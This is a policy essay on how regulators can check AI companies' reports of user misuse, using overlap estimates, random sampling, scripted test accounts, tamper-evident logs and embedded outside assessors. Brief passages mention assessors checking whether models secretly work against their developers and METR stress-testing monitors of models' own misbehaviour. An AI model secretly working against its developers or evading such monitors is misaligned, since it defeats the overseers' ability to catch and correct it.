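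Testing by outside researchers shows how easily people could misuse a model, but not how many do. It can disprove a company's claims about its safeguards, and it can be done before anyone is hurt. Researchers can also see whether the company reacts to their requests, although the company can end the test by banning them for breaking its terms of service.

### Databases built from news reports

The public submits incidents to the AI Incident Database, mostly with links to news coverage, and the database's editors decide which to include. In October 2025, Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents in the database and 5,300 reports about them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incident Monitor in 2023. The monitor's software searches the web for news reports of incidents and sorts them by type.

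Because such databases cover many companies and countries, they can help a regulator notice a new kind of harm, but they cannot show how common that harm is. Abraham and colleagues warn that news coverage leaves out many minor events and gives too much weight to famous ones.

Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the details needed to prevent similar incidents, and that most of the AI Incident Database's main contributors come from civil society. They contrast these contributors with those of an American database of dam failures and near failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. An AI database would be much more useful if developers and police contributed to it.

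Regulators learn little from finding the same case in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, since both rely on the same newspapers. Two lists are much more useful to them when the sources find out about cases in different ways.

### How to estimate what both sources missed

A regulator can use two lists of misuse cases to estimate the total number of cases, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of those fish have marks.

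Suppose that over a year an AI company reports 80 cases of a certain kind, police files hold 50, and 20 cases appear in both. The company therefore reported 20 of the 50 cases that police knew about, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all cases, its 80 reports are 40% of the total, and the total is 200. In general, if the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, and *m* cases appear in both,

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 80 × 50 ÷ 20 = 200

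The two lists together contain 110 different cases, so about 90 appear on neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 140 to 250 cases.

The assumptions are demanding:

- Both lists cover the same kind of misuse, in the same place and period.
- The regulator can recognise the same case on both lists.
- Cases do not differ much in how likely they are to reach a list.
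- A case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second.

Publicity would probably break the last two. A case that appears in the newspapers is likely to reach both lists, because police investigate it and the company searches its records for the name. Suppose 10 of the 20 shared cases were so notorious that both lists were bound to include them. Without them, the company has 70 cases, police have 40, and 10 overlap, which gives an estimate of 280 quieter cases. Adding back the 10 notorious cases makes the total 290, of which the company reported 28%. The simple formula made the total too low and the company's reporting look more complete than it was.

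Referrals cause the same problem. If a company calls the police about a user and also reports the case to the regulator, the case automatically appears on both lists. If 10 of the shared cases began this way, the regulator should remove them from the police list. That leaves 40 cases that police found independently. The company reported 10 of them, or 25%, so the estimated total rises to 320.

The estimate can also be too high. The company may know a user by an email address while the police know him by his legal name, so the regulator may fail to match the two records. If it missed five matches, the true overlap would be 25 and the corrected estimate only 160. The estimate would also be too high if the company mostly reported plans it had interrupted while police mostly recorded completed crimes, because few cases would appear on both lists. A third list, for example from banks, would help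 show which of these problems is present.

No version of the calculation can count cases that had no chance of reaching one of the lists. If a man asks about poison, a company's software misses his questions, and he then gives up the idea, the 90 missing cases do not include him.

### Measuring how many bird strikes go unreported

American aviation has used this kind of comparison for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds. Pilots, airports and airlines report these collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), largely voluntarily. *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009) compared the FAA's database with an engine manufacturer's own list of cases in which birds were sucked into engines. For 1990 to 1994, the FAA had 128 of the manufacturer's 299 cases, or 43%. For 2004 to 2008, it had 247 of 297, or 83%.

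This is the first step of the overlap calculation, with the engine manufacturer in place of the police. But the people who run the FAA's database also add strikes from other sources, and if any of those came from the manufacturer, the overlap would be too large.

Dolbeer got a much lower figure with another method. He chose 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes, which together had 29.23 reported strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings. Other airports certified for passenger flights had about 7. If those 27 airports reported every strike, and animals hit aircraft equally often elsewhere, certified airports as a whole reported 39% of strikes between 2004 and 2008. The true share may have been higher, because airports with many birds have more reason to set up a good wildlife programme.

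The two results are compatible because a bird in an engine is hard to miss and may require expensive repairs, whereas a small bird that bounces off the fuselage may leave only a smear. A regulator studying AI misuse should likewise expect to learn little about reports of harassment from an overlap estimate based on murders.

Dolbeer's later study, from 2015, produced the highest figure. He estimated that 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft at certified airports were reported between 2009 and 2013, and 93% of those that caused damage, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). But AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue to Increase* (2015) says the same study put the figure for all civil aviation at 47%, up from 42% in the previous period. A smaller share of strikes is reported at airports used mainly by private aircraft. Applying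 the 91% figure to all civil aviation would overstate the reporting rate by 44 percentage points.

The bird data also help distinguish better reporting from greater danger. Between 2000 and 2024, reported strikes at certified airports rose from 12.7 to 41.3 per 100,000 take-offs and landings, while strikes that caused damage rose only from 1.40 to 1.46. Over the same period, the average weight of the reported birds fell by 64%. The FAA concludes that people got better at reporting strikes by small birds, which rarely damage aircraft. If AI companies' reports tripled while the number of known victims stayed level and the typical case became less serious, better reporting would probably explain much of that increase too.

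In 2009 Dolbeer advised against making reports of wildlife strikes compulsory, because the voluntary system was already good enough to track national trends. AI regulators should be careful about following that advice. Usually only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, whereas several people may report a wildlife strike. Airport staff filed 63% of the reports in 2024, pilots 18% and air traffic controllers 10%, and 16% of strikes produced more than one type of report. If an airport didn't report a strike, the pilot still might.

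### Employees as a source

Employees can tell a regulator which warnings reviewers dismissed, who overruled them and why. Police files and news databases seldom contain this information. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have described their reported disagreement over the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

Aviation treats reports from employees as routine. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers, according to Wei and Heim. An AI regulator could set up something similar for the people who review flagged conversations, so they could describe a problem without having to accuse their employer of breaking the law.

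California's SB 53 is narrower. It prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose certain information, or from using contracts to silence them. An employee is covered only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

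The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. Reports that reach the state are exempt from the public records law, but from 2027 the attorney general must summarize them each year without names.

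Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The narrow definition may exclude people who see misuse firsthand. A reviewer who reads violent conversations all day may have no responsibility for catastrophic risks, and one who works for a contractor may not count as an employee.

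If SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, it would probably have given little protection to OpenAI reviewers who reported the Tumbler Ridge decision to the attorney general, because the case involved neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation of SB 53. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it protects people who report a suspected violation of the law, so a reviewer who thought OpenAI had made a legal but terrible decision would have struggled to use it.

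### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI this autumn shows how risky it can be for employees to talk to outsiders, even those the company has invited in. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2 October 2026) reported that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

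ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the accounts both sides gave a week later. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the researchers had shared or with whom.

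Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

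Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security flaws that attackers could use, and even a well-meant disclosure by an employee could be unsafe. But OpenAI has neither published the rule it says the researchers broke nor described the breach. The messages to METR, the written policy and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who shared similar material would help settle the question.

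ABC News reports that the three employees OpenAI fired feared the company's communications about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to say may tell an evaluator nothing, and the evaluator won't know what they withheld.

SB 53 might not have helped the researchers. They may well have been covered employees because of their jobs, but METR is not one of the recipients listed in the law, since it is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. A legislature that wants outside evaluators to learn about a company's mistakes could add evaluators to the list, at least when the company has hired them to investigate. It could still let companies restrict a few kinds of information, such as model weights and unpatched security flaws, as long as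 the rule was clear in advance.

### Which kinds of misuse leave traces outside the company?

Outside sources are most useful for learning about fraud and break-ins, because someone has lost money or has records of an intruder, and least useful for learning about plans that never went beyond a conversation.

| Misuse | Who outside may have evidence | What they often cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Victims, banks, police | Which model the fraudster used |
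| Break-ins | Victims' security staff, security companies | Whether a model did the work, and whose |
| Influence operations | Social media platforms, publishers, journalists | Who was behind them, and how they used AI |
| Violent attacks | Police, courts, witnesses | Whether the company had seen a warning |
| Plans that the user abandons or the company interrupts | Usually nobody, unless the user tells someone or buys materials | That the plan existed |
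| Requests that the model refuses | Usually nobody | That anyone asked |

For fraud, a regulator could compare a developer's reports with police and bank records to estimate roughly how much the developer misses. It cannot do this for abandoned or interrupted plans, because there is usually no outside record of them. The problem is most serious for biological weapons, where regulators need to learn of attempts before anyone is harmed. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the apparent attempts mentioned in the California governor's executive order numbered five or five hundred. To find out, a regulator would need to see the developers' own records or talk to employees who had read them.

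## How can a company's own account be checked?

To check what a company says about misuse that only it has seen, a regulator has to demand documents, inspect the detection software, re-read conversations, send test messages, or have the company answer questions about its data. Each method checks something different, and most are still proposals for AI misuse.

### Compelled documents and testimony

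Regulators already demand documents from AI companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

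The FTC can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need a new AI law to check a company's claims about its safeguards. If a company tells customers that trained staff review every serious threat, investigators can check its emails and review records to see whether they do. A company that never made such a promise is harder to accuse of deception, so these investigations put more pressure on companies that say a lot about their safeguards than on those that say nothing.

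Documents and testimony are the best evidence about how staff handled a flagged conversation. They reveal little about misuse that nobody at the company noticed, and they can take a long time to get. If a company refuses an FTC demand, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. British Columbia's privacy commissioner was still in court over OpenAI's records nine months after first asking for them.

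A small state agency may also lack the staff to make sense of what it receives. Arnold and Llerena suggest that outside auditors could gather the facts after a serious incident.

### Inspecting the detection system

An inspector could test a company's misuse classifier directly by running it on conversations that experts have already labelled. Suppose it catches 450 of 500 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 10 of 500 harmless ones. Most of its flags in real use could still be wrong, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If one in 10,000 is harmful, 100 million conversations include 10,000 harmful ones. The classifier would catch 9,000 of those and also flag about 2 million harmless conversations.

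No company would have people read all of those flags. A company would instead raise the score at which the software flags a conversation, or have a second program dismiss most of the flags, and either change could lose many of the 9,000. The inspector therefore has to test the settings the company actually uses, and find out how many flags staff read and how long the rest wait.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, but the software that monitors users is separate from the model. The closest existing exercise for AI was a test of monitors that watch for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models rather than by users. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, recently stress-tested these monitors and has a preliminary agreement to assess them again, according to an OpenAI announcement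 quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An inspector could use similar methods on the software that looks for dangerous users.

### Re-reading a random sample

To estimate what the software misses, the regulator would draw unflagged conversations at random and mix them with flagged ones, so reviewers don't know which are which.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no serious misuse. If the true share of serious misuse is *p*, the chance of drawing 3,000 conversations without a single case is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

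(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* = 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

This calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, assumes that the reviewers recognise every case. If they recognise only 60%, the bound rises to about 1 in 600.

If the company had 100 million unflagged conversations that month, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean that up to 100,000 of them could still be serious misuse. Reviewers can learn almost nothing from the sample about the gravest kinds. Suppose 20 people that month sought help with a biological weapon, in one conversation each, and the software missed them all. The chance that the sample includes any of those conversations is about 0.06%, so reviewers would almost certainly find nothing whether there were 20 such people or none.

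To show that fewer than 20 in 100 million conversations were of this kind, reviewers would have to read about 15 million conversations without finding a case. At five minutes each, that is more than 600 years of work for one full-time reviewer. Software could read them faster, but it might miss the same cases as the company's classifier.

Regulators can do better by sampling where missed cases are likely. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the level that triggers a flag. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 20 serious cases, which implies about 2,000 in the whole group, with a 95% range of roughly 1,200 to 3,100. If the company's flags had caught 8,000 serious cases, they caught at most about 80% of all serious cases. The true figure could be much lower, because the classifier will have scored some misuse far below the level for a flag.

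Reviewers can check the staff's judgement by re-reading a sample of flagged conversations. If they re-read 500 of 10,000 dismissed flags and disagree with 25 of the dismissals, staff probably dismissed about 500 of the 10,000 wrongly. The regulator could also have a sample reviewed of the cases in which the company banned a user but did not tell the police, as with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

For some crimes, a reviewer would have to sample whole user accounts rather than single conversations. A reviewer who sampled one conversation from the 2025 espionage campaign would probably have found nothing wrong with it. Even a whole account might not be enough if the attackers used several.

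The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't give regulators the power to draw such samples. A company could voluntarily draw one itself and publish the results, but readers would have to trust that it drew the sample fairly.

### Test accounts with known content

Grave misuse is rare, but a regulator can create test cases itself. It would open accounts that look like ordinary customers', send scripted conversations about attacks or fraud, and record whether the company blocks each conversation, bans the account or refers it to the police. If the company acts on 150 of 200 conversations, its detection rate for that kind of script is 75%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The regulator does not need to know how common such conversations are in real life.

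Governments have tested airport security this way. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A count of the items screeners confiscated would not have revealed these failures.

The result depends on how realistic the scripts are. Real criminals learn from refusals and change their wording, so a company might catch 90% of the regulator's scripts but a much smaller share of real attempts. The result also depends on the company not recognising the tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI company could watch closely for accounts paid for by a government office, or train its classifier on scripts it had seen before. *Position* (2025), a paper on external evaluations of proprietary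 AI systems, calls for protecting the evaluator's privacy as well as the company's and examines cryptographic and hardware methods for doing so.

A regulator that tests a company with scripted conversations sees only the company's visible reactions. It would need the internal records afterwards to tell whether the software missed a conversation or a reviewer dismissed it. It would also need an arrangement with the police, who could otherwise send officers to someone's home because of a convincing script.

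A programme in which a regulator secretly tests whether an AI company notices dangerous users is still only a proposal.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Samples and documents are useful only if the company has not altered its records. Cryptography can make alterations visible. Software computes a short fingerprint for each record from the record's text and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

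Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a function whose output changes completely if one letter of the input changes. Every night the company sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator, who can't tell from it what users wrote. If someone at the company later rewrites a reviewer's decision from March, every fingerprint from that day on will no longer match the regulator's copies.

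Web browsers rely on public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and those logs use a similar technique. An AI company could also use the technique for flags and decisions. The company could still delete old conversations to protect users' privacy, because the fingerprints can be kept after the text is deleted.

A fingerprint shows only that a record has not changed since the company logged it. The company could still log a false record or leave a conversation out. Test accounts help because the regulator knows which conversations it sent. If the company left out 5% of conversations at random, the chance that all 200 test conversations would be in the log is about 1 in 28,000. A company that left out only its embarrassing decisions would be harder to catch.

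More advanced methods would have a computer prove which model or monitoring software it ran. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen use technology already in commercial production. But Ansari found that these are ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates, and that none of the 20 is adequate against an organisation with a state's capabilities. Regulators usually want verification because they aren't sure the company is cooperating. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

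### Totals instead of conversations

Companies could answer many questions about trends with just a number from their own records, much as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system.

Even totals can expose someone. If a regulator asks how many users in a town wrote about poison, then asks again leaving out one street, the difference between the answers may identify a person. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random number to each answer. With a typical setting, if the true total is 412, the answer would fall between 406 and 418 about 95% of the time. Trends in large totals would remain clear, but an answer about a handful of cases would be nearly useless.

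Companies that refuse to be the first to publish their misuse figures could instead report a joint total. Suppose three companies found 40, 70 and 10 cases. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one company adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. If the three random numbers are 500, 300 and 900, the companies might report 1,440, −130 and −1,190. None of these reveals a company's own count, but they add up to the true total of 120.

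With this method, the regulator would know how much misuse the industry had found but not which company had the most, so it suits research better than enforcement. Neither technique stops a company from entering a false number or searching badly, so an auditor would still have to check both.

Part of the technology for checking a company's account already exists. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses Claude to summarise conversations and group them by subject, so that staff can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. But Anthropic chooses the questions, and the idea of letting a regulator choose them has not yet been put into practice.

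### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

It matters who employs the person carrying out these checks. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants over two years. The regulator assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

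Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors invented or adjusted them so that plants would pass. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the cuts came mainly from the worst polluters.

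The last result is the most encouraging for a regulator because better information changed how the plants behaved without any change to the pollution limits or fines. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

A second experiment in the state suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on random checks alone. The same four economists doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. An AI regulator would likewise need random samples to estimate how much a company misses, and the freedom to follow its suspicions to find the worst cases.

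Illinois law will require frontier developers to be audited from 2028. If the state lets developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement will be much like the one Gujarat's plants had before the reform. Illinois could instead collect fees from developers, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of the work. Random assignment would do less good than in Gujarat, however, because few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and most of them already work with these companies. Repeating the work would also be harder than repeating a chimney reading, because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a message was a threat.

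### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which studies biological threats, but gives them less access and narrower publishing rights.

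METR has six people at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

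That is a clear improvement on earlier terms. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used drafts and further evidence it obtained in writing and in conversation. As late as 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report.

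METR's first high-access assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared in November and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories announced three weeks before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but for much of the argument they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

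METR did use its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, when the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Two of the pilots have published end dates. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce will stay for six weeks from early December.

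| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact, but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential information; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
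| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | OpenAI can redact; nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

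None of OpenAI's four pilots covers how customers misuse its models. OpenAI says the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". METR has a wider remit at Anthropic, and the rule on redacting customer data suggests that its staff may see some of that data, but its published assessments have not covered misuse by customers. A regulator could learn almost nothing from this work so far about how many dangerous users these companies miss.

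An outside assessment of misuse could copy parts of Transluce's arrangements with OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least somebody above the company's managers will see the full findings. A misuse assessor could send such a report to a regulator.

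The programme has disappointed many safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

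The restriction on employees would be serious for misuse, because a reviewer who thought managers had wrongly dismissed a threat would have to go through the company to raise it with an outsider. This would come a few weeks after OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute over sharing information.

The assessors are also funded differently. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) states that Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates for a market-rate fee but refuses any payment that depends on the result. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, and that Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Gujarat's experience supports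 that view. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

Refusing money does not remove that problem either, because the company also controls access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic had not yet published its terms when Gyges wrote in September, but those terms rest on the company's own commitment, and no law obliges it to keep METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an accounting firm with such ties might have to give up the audit.

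An assessor also needs specific claims to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that anyone could prove or disprove. She is writing about loss of control, where nobody has settled how to measure the risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors test specific claims by the developer. Such tests should be easier for misuse. A company could replace an uncheckable statement such as "We take threats seriously" with the claim that its software flags at least 90% of explicit threats to kill a named person. An assessor could then use 200 test conversations to check whether that is roughly true.

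### Bank examiners as a model

Anthropic compares METR's team to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority. They have a legal right to the bank's records and can stay even if the bank wants them to leave. Their agency can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish a criticism.

Resident examiners seem to do some good. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans and steadier earnings, and did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

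But working inside a bank can also make examiners reluctant to challenge it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and depended on their goodwill for information, even though they had the legal power to demand it. One person told him they had seen colleagues adopt the bank's view within weeks.

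The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011, partly in response to such criticism, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften that finding and dismissed her after seven months. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of about 46 hours of recordings she had secretly made. In them, supervisors discuss how to raise a doubtful deal with Goldman without seeming too hostile. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her over her findings, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit.

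One examiner's recordings can't show how common such caution was, but they fit Beim's account, which drew on interviews across the organisation. If examiners with legal powers hesitated to upset a bank, assessors whom a company can dismiss have more reason to hesitate. A regulator could rotate assessors between companies and have staff who never work on site review their conclusions. Test accounts would also help, because the people who run them don't need to meet anyone at the company.

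## What would more reporting cost users and regulators?

Most of what a misuse classifier flags can be harmless, especially when it looks for something rare, such as a user planning violence. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 people who are planning an attack and about 1,000,000 who aren't, so about one flag in a thousand is right.

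If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would look into about a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one. Software that made a tenth as many false alarms would help, but not enough, because still only about one flag in a hundred would identify a dangerous person.

Staff who read flagged conversations can dismiss most false alarms. Under the table's assumptions, a first review dismisses 99% of the harmless users and, by mistake, 10% of the dangerous ones. A second, slower review dismisses 95% of the remaining harmless users and another 10% of the dangerous ones.

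| After | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| First review | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Second review | 802 | 500 | 62% |

At five minutes per user, the first review takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 46 people. The second review, at an hour per user, takes another six people. A company with a billion users can afford to pay them, although it would need about 600 people if the software produced a million flags every month.

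The other drawbacks are harder to accept. Reviewers would have read the private conversations of a million people who had planned no attack, and dismissed 188 people who were planning one. The second review may also help less than the table suggests, because an ambiguous message that misled the first reader could mislead the second. OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker shows how much can depend on one such judgement.

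### What investigators do with bank reports

American banks have had a similar duty for decades. They must file a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions suggest a crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. 464 police, regulatory and security agencies can search FinCEN's database.

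The reports seem to help more with known suspects than with finding new ones. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year began with a filing from a bank or other business. But in 88.6% of the investigations, the database held at least one filing about the main suspect. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" such filings, though FinCEN doesn't say how many of those cases the filings started.

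Anthony (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that the system doesn't work. He estimates that the filings started only about 275 IRS investigations, but this comparison makes the reports look less useful than they are. Most of the 28.7 million filings are routine notices of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must send even if they suspect nothing. The 275 appears to include only investigations that began with one of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which is about one investigation per 17,500 of those reports. Even that ratio leaves out investigations by every other agency.

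The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that about 4% of more than 640,000 reports from 2017 led to follow-up from law enforcement. The share that investigators used may be higher, since they can search the database without contacting the bank.

Estimates of how much work a report takes also differ. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, the institute's survey put it at 21.41 hours per report, while FinCEN estimated 1.98. An AI company that reported the roughly 11,000 users left after the first review would need about 12 full-time staff to write the reports by FinCEN's estimate, and about 130 by the survey's estimate.

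### How high penalties can make reports useless

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains why banks might report too much. A bank can never be sure whether a transaction is criminal, so Kaplow and Shavell's rule for self-reporting needs one more factor. The government fines the bank for missing a crime but not for reporting an innocent customer, so the bank reports whenever

chance that the case is real × chance that the authorities find out × penalty > cost of reporting

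As the penalty rises, the bank reports weaker suspicions. A short report can't convey how suspicious the bank was, so investigators can't pick out the serious cases. At the extreme, the bank reports every transaction, and investigators learn as little as if it had reported none.

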